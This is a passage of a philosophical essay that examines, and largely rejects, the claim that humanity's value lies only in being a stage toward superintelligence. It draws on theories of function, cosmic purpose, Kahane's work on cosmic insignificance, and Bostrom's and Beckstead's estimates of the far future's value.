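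In 1973, Larry Wright proposed a theory of function that doesn't require a designer. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping blood is the heart's function. Building superintelligence is not humanity's function on this theory, because it doesn't explain why humanity exists. People had existed for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone tried to build it, and an event that hasn't happened yet can't explain why its cause exists.

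Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander turned Wright's idea into a theory about natural selection. In their theory, a trait's function is its selected effect, the effect that helped earlier versions of the trait survive and spread. Superintelligence could be humanity's selected effect only if there had been many humanities and those that built superintelligence had left more descendants like themselves. There has been only one humanity, and it has not yet built superintelligence.

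A defender could point to competition within humanity. Societies with better tools often outlast their rivals, and some philosophers now extend the selected-effects account of function to things that persist without reproducing. AI research might then have a function, because AI helps companies and armies survive. But its function would be to help those companies and armies, not to replace the people in them.

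One speculative theory does describe selection on a cosmic scale. The physicist Lee Smolin suggested that every black hole gives birth to a new universe, which inherits its parent's physical constants with small changes. Universes that make many black holes would then have many descendants. Gardner and Conlon (2013), in *Cosmological Natural Selection and the Purpose of the Universe*, express this in the standard mathematics of evolution. Let *c* be a physical constant, *b* the number of black holes in a universe, and *B* the average number of black holes across all universes. In one generation, selection changes the average value of *c* by

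cov(*b*/*B*, *c*),

the covariance between *c* and a universe's relative success in making black holes. Suppose one universe has *c* = 1 and one black hole, and another has *c* = 3 and three black holes. The average value of *c* is 2. If the daughter universes copy their parents exactly, the next generation has one universe with *c* = 1 and three with *c* = 3, so the average rises by 0.5, to 2.5. After many generations, universes would look as if someone had designed them to make black holes, and life would be a by-product.

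ProSocial World's *Could Cosmological Natural Selection Assign a Function to Life* describes a variant in which intelligent beings learn to make new universes with the same laws as their own. Life would then be the universe's reproductive system. Superintelligence might do the reproducing, with humans as an early phase in its development. In that case, humanity would literally have the kind of function that the stage claim gives it. The idea is ingenious, but nobody knows how to test it conclusively. Gardner and Conlon point out that there is no evidence for a multiverse or for universes that inherit constants from their parents.

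The remaining theory is the causal-role theory, which Robert Cummins proposed in 1975. Under it, a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. Pistons contribute to a car's capacity to carry people, and humans contribute to the Earth's capacity to produce superintelligence. The three arguments show that humanity could have a function in this sense, but such functions are common. Humanity also has a causal role in heating the climate and wiping out other species, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, under this theory, a part can have a function in causing disease or death.

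Having a causal role also doesn't mean that something ought to perform it. Cummins rejects the demand that a theory of function explain malfunction. On this account, a heart with a hole in it that can't circulate enough blood lacks the function of doing so. Likewise, a humanity that never built superintelligence would not have failed at anything. Even selected effects create no moral obligation, since people's reproductive organs have a function in the full biological sense and nobody is obliged to have children.

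Lovelock's picture also fits organisational accounts of function quite well. On these accounts, a part has a function if it helps to maintain a system that maintains it in turn, as the heart keeps alive the body that feeds it. Lovelock expects cyborgs to need organic life, at least at first, to keep the Earth cool. If they protected organic life for that reason, it would have the function of regulating the climate. That would be a reason to preserve organic life, the opposite of what people usually infer from calling humanity a stage.

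### Cosmic purpose without a designer

The best case for giving humanity a function in the stronger sense is that the universe may have a purpose even though nobody designed it. Thomas Nagel argued in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012) that the standard materialist view of evolution can't explain consciousness, reason and value. He suggested that some laws of nature may be teleological, meaning that they favour certain outcomes. The London Review of Books quotes his remark that each human life is part of "the universe gradually waking up". According to Commonweal, most scientists and philosophers think that cosmic purpose explains nothing, but Nagel's proposal at least doesn't rely on a god or a will.

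In *Purposeful universe*, the philosopher Philip Goff offers a different argument, which he develops in his book *Why?* (2023). Several numbers in physics must fall within a very narrow range for life to be possible. If the cosmological constant, which governs the accelerating expansion of the universe, were a little larger, matter would have flown apart before it could form stars. If it were negative, the universe would have collapsed at once. Goff puts the odds of all these numbers being right by chance at less than 1 in 10<sup>136</sup>. He concludes that the numbers are what they are *because* they allow for life, which has objective value.

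Many physicists prefer the explanation that there are countless universes with different physical constants, so a few are bound to suit life. Goff argues that this makes the same mistake as seeing a gambler on an extraordinary run of luck when you enter a casino and inferring that the casino is full. Other gamblers make it more likely that someone will have such a run, but they don't affect the chance that the first one you see will. Likewise, other universes would not make it more likely that this one suits life. Goff considers Nagel's laws and a designer with limited powers as possible sources of the purpose, but he favours the view that the universe is itself a conscious mind.

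The argument is contestable, because calculating the odds of a physical constant requires knowing how likely each value was in advance, and physicists have only one universe to observe. Even if Goff is right, he hasn't shown that the purpose is superintelligence. The constants that allow for silicon chips also allow for flowers and music, so fine-tuning gives us no reason to think that the chips in particular are the purpose. Goff's examples of what makes this universe better than one containing only hydrogen include plants, animals and people who can fall in love. If the universe exists for these, human beings are already part of its purpose.

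A defender of the stage claim would therefore need a reason to think that the purpose includes superintelligence and excludes humans. Tim Mulgan argues for the second part in LSE's *What If God Is Just Not That Into You?*, where he defends "ananthropocentric purposivism", the view that there is a cosmic purpose but human beings are irrelevant to it. Goff, recommending Mulgan's book on Five Books, describes humans on this view as an accidental by-product "on the way to a greater form of life and intelligence". This resembles the stage claim, but if humanity is an accident and irrelevant to the purpose, it isn't a means to it, just as sawdust isn't a means to making a table.

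It would also remain unclear why anyone should serve the purpose, as Nozick's example of people bred by aliens for food illustrates. Goff's own objection to the traditional God is that even a perfectly good creator would have no right to let people suffer for a greater good, just as a doctor has no right to kill one patient and use the organs to save five. If a creator may not do that, it is hard to see how engineers could have the right to do it for a purpose that belongs to no one. A cosmic purpose also would not make each person's contribution larger. The Blog of the APA's *Would Our Lives Be More Meaningful If the Universe Had a Purpose* (2024) asks why a purpose for the whole universe should change how much one person's actions cause.

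### From inevitable to good

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what *is* to claims about what *ought* to be without explaining how. Inferring that superintelligence is good because it is inevitable makes the same move. Death is inevitable too, but it is still worth treating illness to delay it.

A reader who commented on the e/acc notes imagines a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but instead explains that it is the will of the universe for her to die, so that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body can nourish younger living things. The chemistry is correct, but no one would accept it as a reason to withhold treatment.

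Sutton doesn't make this mistake. He says succession could turn out well or badly, and he has other reasons for optimism, such as the long human effort to understand the mind and his low opinion of how people have run things so far. Patel answered that the Bolshevik Revolution was a change too, and that he would want to know what kind of change succession would bring before supporting it.

People can't have a duty to prevent what they can't prevent, so if succession is certain, they should try to improve it instead of trying to avert it. But the same reasoning applies to disasters. Sailors who can't save a sinking ship should see to the lifeboats, for example. The inevitability of succession therefore doesn't mean people have to welcome it.

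The phrase "the point of view of the universe" makes it easier to move from calling an event major to calling it good. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick used it to say that one person's good matters no more than another's, which is a claim about value. Sutton uses it to pick out major events in cosmic history. An event can be major without being good, like the asteroid impact that killed off most of the dinosaurs.

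### From latest to highest

Whatever comes last in a series need not be the best thing in it. Blind cave fish, for example, descend from fish that could see, and many parasites have lost organs that their ancestors had. The Sun will end as a black dwarf, a cold lump that no longer shines.

The series also depends on who draws it up. Sutton sorts things by how they come into being, so design gets a stage to itself and humans share one with moss. Lovelock sorts history by how the Earth uses the energy of sunlight. According to the London Review of Books, his first great leap is photosynthesis and his second is the steam engine that Thomas Newcomen built in 1712 to pump water out of coal mines. The third is the conversion of sunlight into information by cyborgs. A historian who sorted events by the growth of sympathy might put the abolition of slavery near the top and leave out computers altogether.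 Each list is accurate, but its author decided what to count before finding out what came last. (If the series continues, superintelligence will be a stage on the way to something else.)

A defender could reply that progress can be measured independently. In *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2015) proposes measuring complexity by energy rate density, the energy that flows through a system each second divided by the system's mass. An adult who weighs 65 kg and eats about 2,800 kilocalories a day uses roughly 136 watts, or about 2 watts per kilogram. The Sun is far more powerful, but it has so much more mass that its energy rate density is far lower.

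| System | Watts per kilogram, approximately |
|---|---|
| Galaxies | 0.000001 to 0.001 |
| The Sun today | 0.0002 |
| A leaf during photosynthesis | 1 |
| The human body | 2 |
| The human brain | 20 |
| Human society | 50 |
| Machines, from early engines to modern jets | 10 to 3,000 |

The figures generally rise over 14 billion years, and Chaisson (2014), in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, calls the measure objective. It is certainly less arbitrary than a personal selection of events, but it doesn't track intelligence. Chaisson says that humans score no higher than is typical for mammals. Jet aircraft outrank both the brain and the whole of human society, so if a high score made something humanity's successor, they would have succeeded us decades ago. A half-kilogram hairdryer using 1,500 watts scores 3,000, which is 150 times as much as the brain.

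Chaisson expects some outliers and says that the overall trend matters more than the exact values. This is a fair defence of the trend, but it doesn't help show that superintelligence in particular is the next step up, because that claim depends on the scores of individual systems being meaningful. Efficiency makes the problem worse. If two equally intelligent machines weighed the same but one used half as much power, the better-engineered machine would count as half as complex.

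In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014), Chaisson suggests that his survey of cosmic history may offer humanity "some guidance". He draws that history as an arrow, but warns beneath the diagram that the arrowhead implies no direction except towards greater disorder, and that the data contain no evidence of "any purpose, plan or design".

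## Does being small, brief and surpassed reduce humanity's value?

Even if humanity has no function in the history of the universe, the length of that history can make humanity look worthless. De Garis puts this most plainly in the "Big Picture" argument of *The Artilect War*. People live "a puny 80 years" in a universe that is billions of years old and contains a trillion trillion stars. Their preoccupations seem pathetic in comparison, so the Cosmists want to build machines that can explore the cosmos and reshape it.

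The astronomer Martin Rees estimates in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015) that biological brains will do abstract thinking for tens of millennia at most before machines overtake them. The machines might then continue thinking for billions of years, which would make humans a "transient and primitive precursor" of machine culture.

As an argument for the stage claim, the thought runs as follows.

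1. Human history fills a tiny share of cosmic time and space.
2. Machine minds could last for billions of years and spread far beyond the Earth.
3. From the cosmic standpoint, whatever fills a tiny share of time and space has no final value, or none that counts.

So humanity's worth lies only in what it produces.

Rees asserts only the first two steps. De Garis hints at the third without defending it.

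### How small is humanity's share?

Humans have existed for about 300,000 years. The table compares that with the age of the universe and with several estimates of how long its contents will last.

| Span of time | Years | Humanity's share so far |
|---|---|---|
| The universe to date | 13.8 billion | 1 part in 46,000 |
| The universe from start to finish, if it collapses | 33 billion | 1 part in 110,000 |
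| Until ordinary stars have burned out | up to 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 part in 3 billion |
| Until black holes have evaporated | up to 10<sup>100</sup> | 1 part in 3 × 10<sup>94</sup> |

The 33-billion-year figure comes from *The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025). Recent sky surveys suggest that dark energy, which drives the universe's accelerating expansion, changes over time. In the model Luu and colleagues fit to the data, the universe stops expanding about 11 billion years from now and collapses about 9 billion years after that. The two longest spans come from *A Dying Universe*, in which Fred Adams and Gregory Laughlin assume that expansion continues. Nobody knows yet which is right. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) lists three possible fates: a violent "Big Rip", a gentler expansion without end, and a collapse.

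Humanity's share of time is tiny in every row, so the first step of the argument is true. But the share shrinks by a factor of more than 10<sup>89</sup> between the second row and the last. If the worth of human lives depended on that share, astronomers could discover that a child's life was worth far less than her parents had thought, just by measuring dark energy more precisely.

The third step also counts against superintelligence. A machine mind that lasted ten billion years would exist for only 1 part in 10<sup>90</sup> of a universe that lasted 10<sup>100</sup> years, a far smaller fraction than an 80-year life is of cosmic history so far. The philosopher Nick Hughes, in Aeon's *Just a recent blip in the cosmos, are humans insignificant?* (2017), cites an estimate of two trillion galaxies in the observable universe, so even the asteroid-sized machine that de Garis imagines would be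 tiny by comparison. Anyone who dismisses humanity for being small and brief therefore has to dismiss superintelligence too, and so has to give up the stage claim.

### Why size and age don't change value

Guy Kahane's *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2013) is the most thorough reply to the argument from scale. Kahane first argues that whether anything has objective value doesn't depend on the size of the universe. If science leaves no room for objective value, there would be none even in a universe the size of a matchbox, and if there is objective value, it would exist even in an infinite universe.

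Kahane argues that it makes no sense to think human beings have little intrinsic value because they are so small, since a thing's surroundings can't affect its intrinsic value. If pain is bad because of how it feels, it is equally bad in a giant and in a Lilliputian, and in a small universe and an infinite one. Danaher (2013), in *Are we cosmically insignificant?*, offers a good test by imagining a universe the size of a football field that contains nothing except a child being tortured. If that universe shrank to the size of a bedroom, the torture would be no worse.

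A defender of the argument could reply that some final value may depend on a thing's relations, as with Korsgaard's mink coat, and that being tiny compared with the universe is a relation. Kahane admits this, but calls it "no more than an uninteresting logical possibility". The clearest cases of final value, such as the badness of pain and the moral significance of persons, seem to be intrinsic. Even where final value depends on relations, nobody has explained why relative size should matter. Few people would prefer an immense heap of dung to a diamond, and most think that distance and location make no moral difference.

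Kahane does think that one relation, rarity, matters. A broken antique statue is more precious if few others like it survive. If intelligent life exists only on Earth, its rarity adds to its value, and a larger and emptier universe makes it rarer still. This part of the argument is less secure, since people may prize rare things only because they are hard to replace. But if relations do affect humanity's final value, rarity is the best-understood example, and it suggests that a vast, empty universe would raise that value.

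### Value and significance

Kahane still thinks that people who feel insignificant under the night sky are worried about something real, namely significance, which differs from value. A thing is significant if it has or brings about enough value to make a real difference, and so deserves attention. A stain on a suit is bad, but it would be wrong to fuss about it beside the victims of a terrible accident. The stain is still just as bad, but it no longer deserves attention because something far worse is in view.

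Significance therefore tends to shrink as the view widens. An accident that fills pages of the local newspaper might get a footnote in a history of the county and nothing in a history of England. Kahane argues that other valuable things compete for attention but empty space doesn't, so the size of the universe doesn't by itself reduce human affairs to nothing. One person's suffering may go unnoticed in a crowd of sufferers, but if that person is alone, it matters as much in a vast empty hall as in a closet.

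Danaher turns this into a formula, in which a thing's significance is its value divided by the value of everything in the universe. The size of the universe doesn't appear in the formula. If a universe contains 50 units of happiness and 50 of misery, they cancel out and the fraction is undefined, although neither the happiness nor the misery is trivial. Adding the two amounts together, instead of subtracting one from the other, would solve this.

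The formula shows how building a superintelligence would affect humanity's significance. Suppose human history is worth 100 units and nothing else in the universe is worth anything, so humanity accounts for all the value there is. If people then build a superintelligence worth 9,900 units, humanity's share falls to 1%, but human history is still worth 100. A successor can therefore make humanity less significant without making it less valuable. For humanity to become merely a means, it would have to lose its final value.

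### If nobody else is out there

In a later paper, *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, Kahane sets out the case for humanity's significance in steps. ("Importance" here means the same as "significance".)

1. How important a thing is in some domain depends on how much difference it makes to the total final value in that domain, compared with other things there.
2. So how important it is on the cosmic scale depends on how much difference it makes to the value of the whole universe.
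3. If it is the only thing with final value, it makes all the difference.
4. Life on Earth has final value.

So if nothing beyond the Earth has final value, life on Earth is as important, on the cosmic scale, as anything can be.

Kahane extends his argument from life on Earth to humanity by adding the common belief that human beings have much more value than other animals. The philosopher David Benatar objects that the argument would also make toads impressive on the cosmic scale. Kahane accepts this, saying that if the Earth has the only life there is, a toad is astonishing, and people miss this only because they live among so many other animals.

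The conclusion concerns humanity as a whole. Hardly anyone is significant as an individual, even on Earth, because each person shares the planet with billions of others. The conclusion also depends on humans being alone in the universe, which people may never be able to confirm. In the comments under Kahane's short essay *Anybody Out There?*, one reader points out that confirming it would require a search of the entire universe, although an alien fleet could disprove it. Another adds that the universe is expanding so fast that some galaxies will always be out of reach, and asks whether beings who could never affect humans should count. On Kahane's view they should, because the cosmic standpoint includes everything.

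If the universe is full of intelligent life, humanity is not very significant, and it is even less significant if older civilisations have achieved far more. But this wouldn't support the stage claim, because a superintelligence built on Earth would face the same comparison. Rees also suggests that life around older stars could have had a head start and moved on to machines long ago. If so, superintelligence exists whether or not humans build one, and humanity is also worth less as a means to it.

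### Does importance require causal reach?

Hughes and Benatar think Kahane has missed what troubles people. They argue that people feel small because they can't affect anything beyond their own planet, and that being alone in the universe wouldn't change this. Their objection lends support to the stage claim, because Rees expects machines to change the world, and perhaps what lies beyond it, more drastically than people ever will. If importance required influence over distant galaxies, humanity's best hope of being important would be to build something with that influence.

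Kahane considers what influence would be worth if it had no effect on value. He imagines a device that changes the orbits of planets in faraway galaxies where nothing lives or ever could. Its users would have enormous causal power, and at first they might feel proud of it. But they would have no reason to move any planet, and few people would want to use the device in the hope of becoming important. The same applies to a superintelligence that rearranged whole galaxies without benefiting anyone, including itself.

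Benatar's position is harder to answer, because he seems to require influence that also makes a difference to value. He argues that nothing people do on Earth has any effect beyond it, so their lives have no significant impact on the wider universe and therefore no importance there. Kahane replies that this confuses affecting the universe as a whole with affecting its other parts. A few weeks of agony at the end of a fairly pleasant life have no effect on the decades before, yet they make the life as a whole much worse. Similarly, what happens on Earth could determine whether the universe is good or bad overall, even if it affects nothing elsewhere.

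Kahane's other example is Franz Kafka, who asked a friend to burn his manuscripts. Kahane thinks that if the friend had done so, Kafka would still have been an extraordinarily important writer, although nobody would have known. This example is less convincing, because many people would call the lost novels great but keep the word "important" for books that somebody read. The painful death example is enough for Kahane's purpose.

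### In a million years

Thomas Nagel's essay "The Absurd" (1971; also in *Mortal Questions*, 2012) considers the complaint that nothing people do now will matter in a million years. Nagel answers that, by the same reasoning, nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that today's actions won't matter then. The complaint also assumes what it is meant to prove. Whether someone's misery today will matter in a million years depends on whether it matters at all, so nobody can know that it won't matter then without already knowing that it doesn't matter at all.

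This reply is a bigger problem for defenders of the stage claim than for ordinary pessimists. A pessimist can agree that the distant future doesn't matter now, but defenders of the stage claim can't, because they say that people matter now for the sake of minds that may exist in a million years. If the distant future can give present lives value, they need to explain why present lives can't still matter in the distant future.

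### Is there a cosmic point of view?

The philosopher Bernard Williams rejects the whole discussion. In *The Human Prejudice*, he says that people who find human life absurd because it is cosmically unimportant are in a muddle. They think that human activities have failed a test of cosmic significance, when in fact there is no such test. The idea of importance "in the scheme of things" is left over from a time when people believed that God was watching them. Without it, human activities can have or lack significance only from the human point of view, and from there they plainly have it. (Williams goes on to defend a loyalty to human beings, which is a separate matter.)

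Kahane answers that Williams confuses the scope of a judgement with the source of value. Judging from the cosmic standpoint means taking everything into account, which doesn't require a cosmic observer or values built into the universe. Even if all value comes from human attitudes, people can still judge that a prehistoric animal's agony was bad, though it died millions of years before anyone had those attitudes. Human values can apply to distant galaxies in the same way.

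Kahane is right about scope, but Williams also denies that anyone can make sense of the claim that it is simply better for one sort of creature to flourish than another. This remains a difficulty for ranking humanity against a machine civilisation, which requires putting very different kinds of life on one scale. Kahane says, correctly, that people compare values all the time, but he admits that the comparisons are often imprecise.

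The argument from scale fails whether Williams or Kahane is right. If Williams is right, there is no cosmic standpoint from which humanity could be worthless or superintelligence precious. If Kahane is right, there is such a standpoint, but from it the size and duration of something do not affect its value.

### Being surpassed

Humanity might also seem to lose its value if AI surpasses it. Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), who include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, describe AI as the fourth in a series of blows to human self-importance. Copernicus moved humans from the centre of the universe, Darwin placed them among the other animals, and Freud argued that the conscious mind is not in charge. AI now challenges the belief that humans are the most intelligent beings.

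That may well change how people see themselves, but the earlier blows didn't make anyone less valuable. Kahane asks why it should matter where in the universe people live, and points out that in Dante's *Inferno* Satan is at the exact centre. Before Copernicus, people already believed in minds greater than their own. Most Christians thought that God was infinitely greater than they were, and that angels were greater too, but they still thought it mattered a great deal what became of human beings.

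### The regress of stages

A defender could say that humans would produce superintelligence but did not produce God or the angels, and that perhaps a thing becomes merely instrumental when it gives rise to something greater. De Garis (2001), in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, calls the machines "the next rung up the ladder", but they would probably not be the last. The first superintelligence would be well placed to design a better one, which could design a better one still. On this view, each would be merely a means to the next. If the series ends, only its last member has final value. If it never ends, nothing in it has final value, so nothing in it has instrumental value either, because a means needs an end worth reaching.

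If only the last stage counts, a superintelligence could have final value because it was too incompetent to build a successor. A more competent one would lose its final value on the day its successor arrived, even though its thoughts and experiences had not changed. Both results are strange. The rule also applies to the past. People in the fourteenth century helped to produce a richer and better-informed humanity, so if that counts as something greater, they were merely means to the people alive today.

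One possible reply is that the whole ascent has final value, rather than any single stage. But humanity would then be part of what is valuable, just as the first movement of a symphony is part of the work and not merely a means to the last movement.

A better reply is that an earlier stage becomes a means only if the gain in value is large enough. Suppose a stage is merely a means if the next one is worth at least a million times as much. De Garis thinks that one true "artilect", his word for a godlike machine, would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings, which is far more than a million times the value of everyone alive. But if the next machine were worth only ten times as much as the first, the first would keep its final value. The regress would therefore stop as long as progress slowed down, which is plausible because physics limits how much computing a lump of matter can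 do.

This reply makes the age of the universe irrelevant, because extra time matters only if it brings extra value. A superintelligence that existed for a single afternoon would turn humanity into a means if that afternoon were valuable enough, while a mould that grew for ten billion years would not. Extra minds also matter only if they bring extra value, and their numbers are the basis of a separate argument.

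The reply also has trouble with gradual change. Suppose people improve themselves in 36 steps, and each step multiplies the value of their civilisation by ten. The final stage is worth 10<sup>36</sup> times as much as the first, but no step multiplies value by a million, so no stage is merely a means. If engineers made the same gain in one jump, humanity would be merely a means. It is hard to believe that the status of people alive today depends on how many intermediate versions their descendants go through. A defender could instead compare each stage with any later one. That would make humanity merely a means in both cases, but the first superintelligence might again count as merely a means, because a distant descendant might be worth a million times as much.

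The reply also lacks an explanation of how a large gain could turn an end into a means. A successor can be worth a million times as much as humanity only if humanity is worth something, since a million times zero is zero. De Garis himself says that human extinction would be a tragedy, though a lesser one than never building the machines. His view therefore implies that humanity is more than a means, even though he thinks the machines matter more.

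The argument now depends on the comparison of value, and de Garis gives little support for his side of it. His figure of a trillion trillion trillion matches the ratio of two raw speeds estimated in *The Artilect War*, where an asteroid-sized machine flips 10<sup>52</sup> bits a second and a human brain about 10<sup>16</sup>. He concedes that speed doesn't automatically bring intelligence, and he gives no reason to think that worth rises in proportion to either. Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio are more careful in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. They would welcome rule by conscious machines, but they think the future would look rather bleak if the machines had no inner life, however intelligent they were.

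## What follows from the number of minds that the future could hold?

De Garis multiplied the worth of his machines by their computing speed. Bostrom's comparison is better founded, because he uses computing power only to work out how many people could live. If the future could hold vastly more happy people than the present, and people alive today will decide whether it does, most of humanity's value may lie in what it leads to.

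### From stars to lives

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts from the energy that stars pour into empty space. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support lives worth living, so something is lost every year that nobody does. To estimate the loss, Bostrom takes the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumes that it has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. A planet-sized computer drawing on one star might perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10<sup>17</sup>. If a computer that did what a brain does would have the same experiences, the number of human minds the supercluster could run at once is

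10<sup>13</sup> × 10<sup>42</sup> ÷ 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>38</sup>.

If each life lasts a hundred years, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10<sup>38</sup> fewer lives. That is about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> lives a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10<sup>29</sup>.

For readers who doubt that computers could have experiences, Bostrom counts only biological people. If ten billion could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10<sup>23</sup>, and each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. He leaves out the rest of the universe because other civilisations are more likely to have settled distant regions first.

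*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) estimates how much human life the future could hold. If Earth's population stayed at a billion for a billion years, there would be 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a century each. If people settled space, there could be at least 10<sup>34</sup> years of biological human life, or 10<sup>32</sup> lives. If human minds ran on computers, there could be at least 10<sup>54</sup> years of life.

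That last figure seems to be wrong. Bostrom equates it with 10<sup>71</sup> operations, but at 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, these would provide 10<sup>54</sup> *seconds* of experience, or about 3 × 10<sup>46</sup> years. The correction divides the estimate by about 30 million but makes almost no difference to the argument, because the number is still enormous.

These numbers should matter to anyone who thinks that a good life counts for as much when there are many others like it, and for as much in the future as now. That person doesn't have to be a utilitarian, and could value friendship, good character and art as well as happiness.

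### Why the far future dominates

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, gives a more careful version of the argument. He divides history into periods of, say, a century, scores each by how well it goes, and adds up the scores. This requires four assumptions:

- The value a period adds doesn't depend on what happens in other periods.
- A period in which people live good lives is better than an empty one.
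- It doesn't matter when a period occurs.
- A one-in-ten chance of something good is worth a tenth as much as the thing itself.

To defend the claim that periods count independently, Beckstead imagines world leaders who have decided to build a system to deflect asteroids, mostly for future generations. Scientists then discover that life on Earth came from an earlier civilisation, now out of reach, whose many members had wonderful lives. It would be odd for the leaders to decide that the system now mattered less because the universe had already contained so much good.

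He borrows an example about timing from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Someone buries broken glass in a wood, and a child steps on it. The injury is just as bad if it happens in 110 years as in ten, but an economist who discounted harms by 5% a year would count the later injury as less than a hundredth as bad.

Beckstead then puts the chance that humanity lasts a billion years at 1% or more. If it does, he thinks there is at least a 1% chance that it will spread to other stars and last for 100 trillion years, about as long as some stars will burn. The expected length of the future is then at least

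1% × 1% × 100 trillion years = 10 billion years.

If later centuries go about as well as this one, the future is worth 100 million times as much as the past hundred years. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would then add 10,000 expected years, worth a hundred times as much as making the present century go twice as well.

On Beckstead's view, ordinary good deeds can still be important, because people who receive help often go on to do useful things, and the effects may last a very long time. But most of a deed's value would then come from those later effects, and the same reasoning applies to people. If what they lead to is worth 100 million times as much as their own century, most of their value is instrumental.

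### Whose survival counts?

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end "Earth-originating intelligent life" early, or to ruin its prospects permanently and drastically. He chose this phrase over "the human species" because he sees no reason to think the boundaries of a biological species match what is valuable. Descendants who had changed too much to have children with today's humans might still live very well. He thinks permanently ruling out such changes might itself be an existential catastrophe.

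This definition makes human survival partly a means. Suppose a plague kills every human. If nothing else on Earth could build a civilisation, the plague is an existential catastrophe. If conscious machines could already carry on without people and would have good lives, it might not be one. Human survival is only partly a means because humans are themselves intelligent life from Earth and could make up much of the future that the definition is meant to protect.

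According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Bostrom's former research centre at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, sometimes called threats to intelligent life in general "x-risk" and threats to humans in particular "hx-risk". The essay cites no source for these labels. The institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* does not use the term "hx-risk", but it clearly makes the distinction. It says that if humans were to "merge or replace ourselves with intelligent machines", this would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, though it might be one if the machines had much worse lives than humans do.

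AI Frontiers also says that utilitarians see preventing human extinction as merely nice to have. Bostrom's definition does not imply this, because it picks out a class of disasters and leaves open how bad other disasters are. In the same 2013 paper, he suggests that anyone who is confident that genocide is wrong should think that killing everyone is wrong too.

Other authors define existential risk by the human species. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* quotes a Cambridge research centre on threats to "our entire species", and notes that Bostrom himself once wrote of threats to "humankind as a whole". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats human extinction as existential on the assumption that it would also end humanity's prospects. That assumption is reasonable for now, because no machine could yet continue civilisation alone. The two definitions would differ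 in practice only once a machine could do so.

### A worked sum

Let *F* be the final value of the lives people are living now, and *V* the value of the long future if it happens. Let *d* be the difference that present-day humanity makes to the probability of that future. The value of present-day humanity, counting both kinds, is then

*F* + *d* × *V*.

The unit is one good human life, so eight billion people give *F* = 8 × 10<sup>9</sup>. The values of *d* below are invented, and those of *V* are Bostrom's, with his last estimate corrected.

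| The long future | *V* | *d* | *d* × *V* | *F* | *F* as a share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes after | 0 | – | 0 | 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> | All of it |
| People on Earth | 10<sup>16</sup> | 0.1 | 10<sup>15</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 1 part in 125,000 |
| People among the stars | 10<sup>32</sup> | 0.1 | 10<sup>31</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> | About 1 part in 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Minds on computers, which would exist anyway | 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> | 0 | 0 | 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> | All of it |

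The share varies enormously between rows, but *F* stays the same. If people on Earth have a billion years ahead of them, more than 99.999% of present-day humanity's value is instrumental, so it's fair to call that value *mostly* instrumental. But humanity is *merely* instrumental only if *F* is zero, and no value of *d* or *V* can show that it is.

As with de Garis's machines, the comparison gives a reason to think *F* isn't zero. Bostrom gets his huge totals by counting lives much like those of people today, so if such lives were worth nothing, *V* would be zero too.

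In the last row humanity is no longer needed, so the instrumental part disappears and *F* remains.

### Would the minds have to be superintelligent?

The argument does not require the future to belong to superintelligence. Humans and their biological descendants could live the 10<sup>16</sup> lives on Earth or the 10<sup>32</sup> among the stars. If they did, *V* would be part of humanity's own final value. People alive today would be a means to it only in the way that grandparents are a means to their grandchildren, and humanity as a whole would not be a means to anything else.

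By the 2003 paper's estimate, the supercluster could hold 10<sup>15</sup> times as many simulated people as biological ones, so someone who simply wants the largest number will choose computers. But the simulated people are human minds, whose experiences would be much like those of people today, and they need not be superintelligent.

If each star's computer ran one gigantic mind instead, the supercluster would hold 10<sup>13</sup> minds rather than 10<sup>38</sup>, so each would have to be worth 10<sup>25</sup> human lives to make up for the loss. Perhaps each would be, if machines can have well-being and some of them could get much more of it than humans do from the same resources. But the number of stars isn't evidence for either of those claims.

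Superintelligence might still be the best way to *reach* a populous future. Bostrom expects a civilisation with fully developed technology to be superintelligent or to have superintelligent advisers, who could foresee dangers and plan around them. In that case, superintelligence would be a means to many good lives, some or all of which might be human.

### Do people who may never exist count?

The argument also depends on whether creating a happy person makes the world better, as the total view holds. On a *person-affecting* view, people should mainly consider those who exist or will exist anyway, and no one loses anything if a possible person never comes into existence.

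In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimates the loss from extinction on such a view, which doesn't count the trillions of lives that would never begin. Six billion people were alive when he wrote, and each would lose about 40 years, for a total of 240 billion years of life. This would be a huge disaster, but he puts it in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease.

A strict person-affecting view also undermines the stage claim, because a superintelligence that nobody has built is only a possible being. If it's no loss when a happy child is never conceived, the same is true of a happy machine that is never switched on. People might still build one to help those already alive, but they couldn't justify their own existence by the good of creating it.

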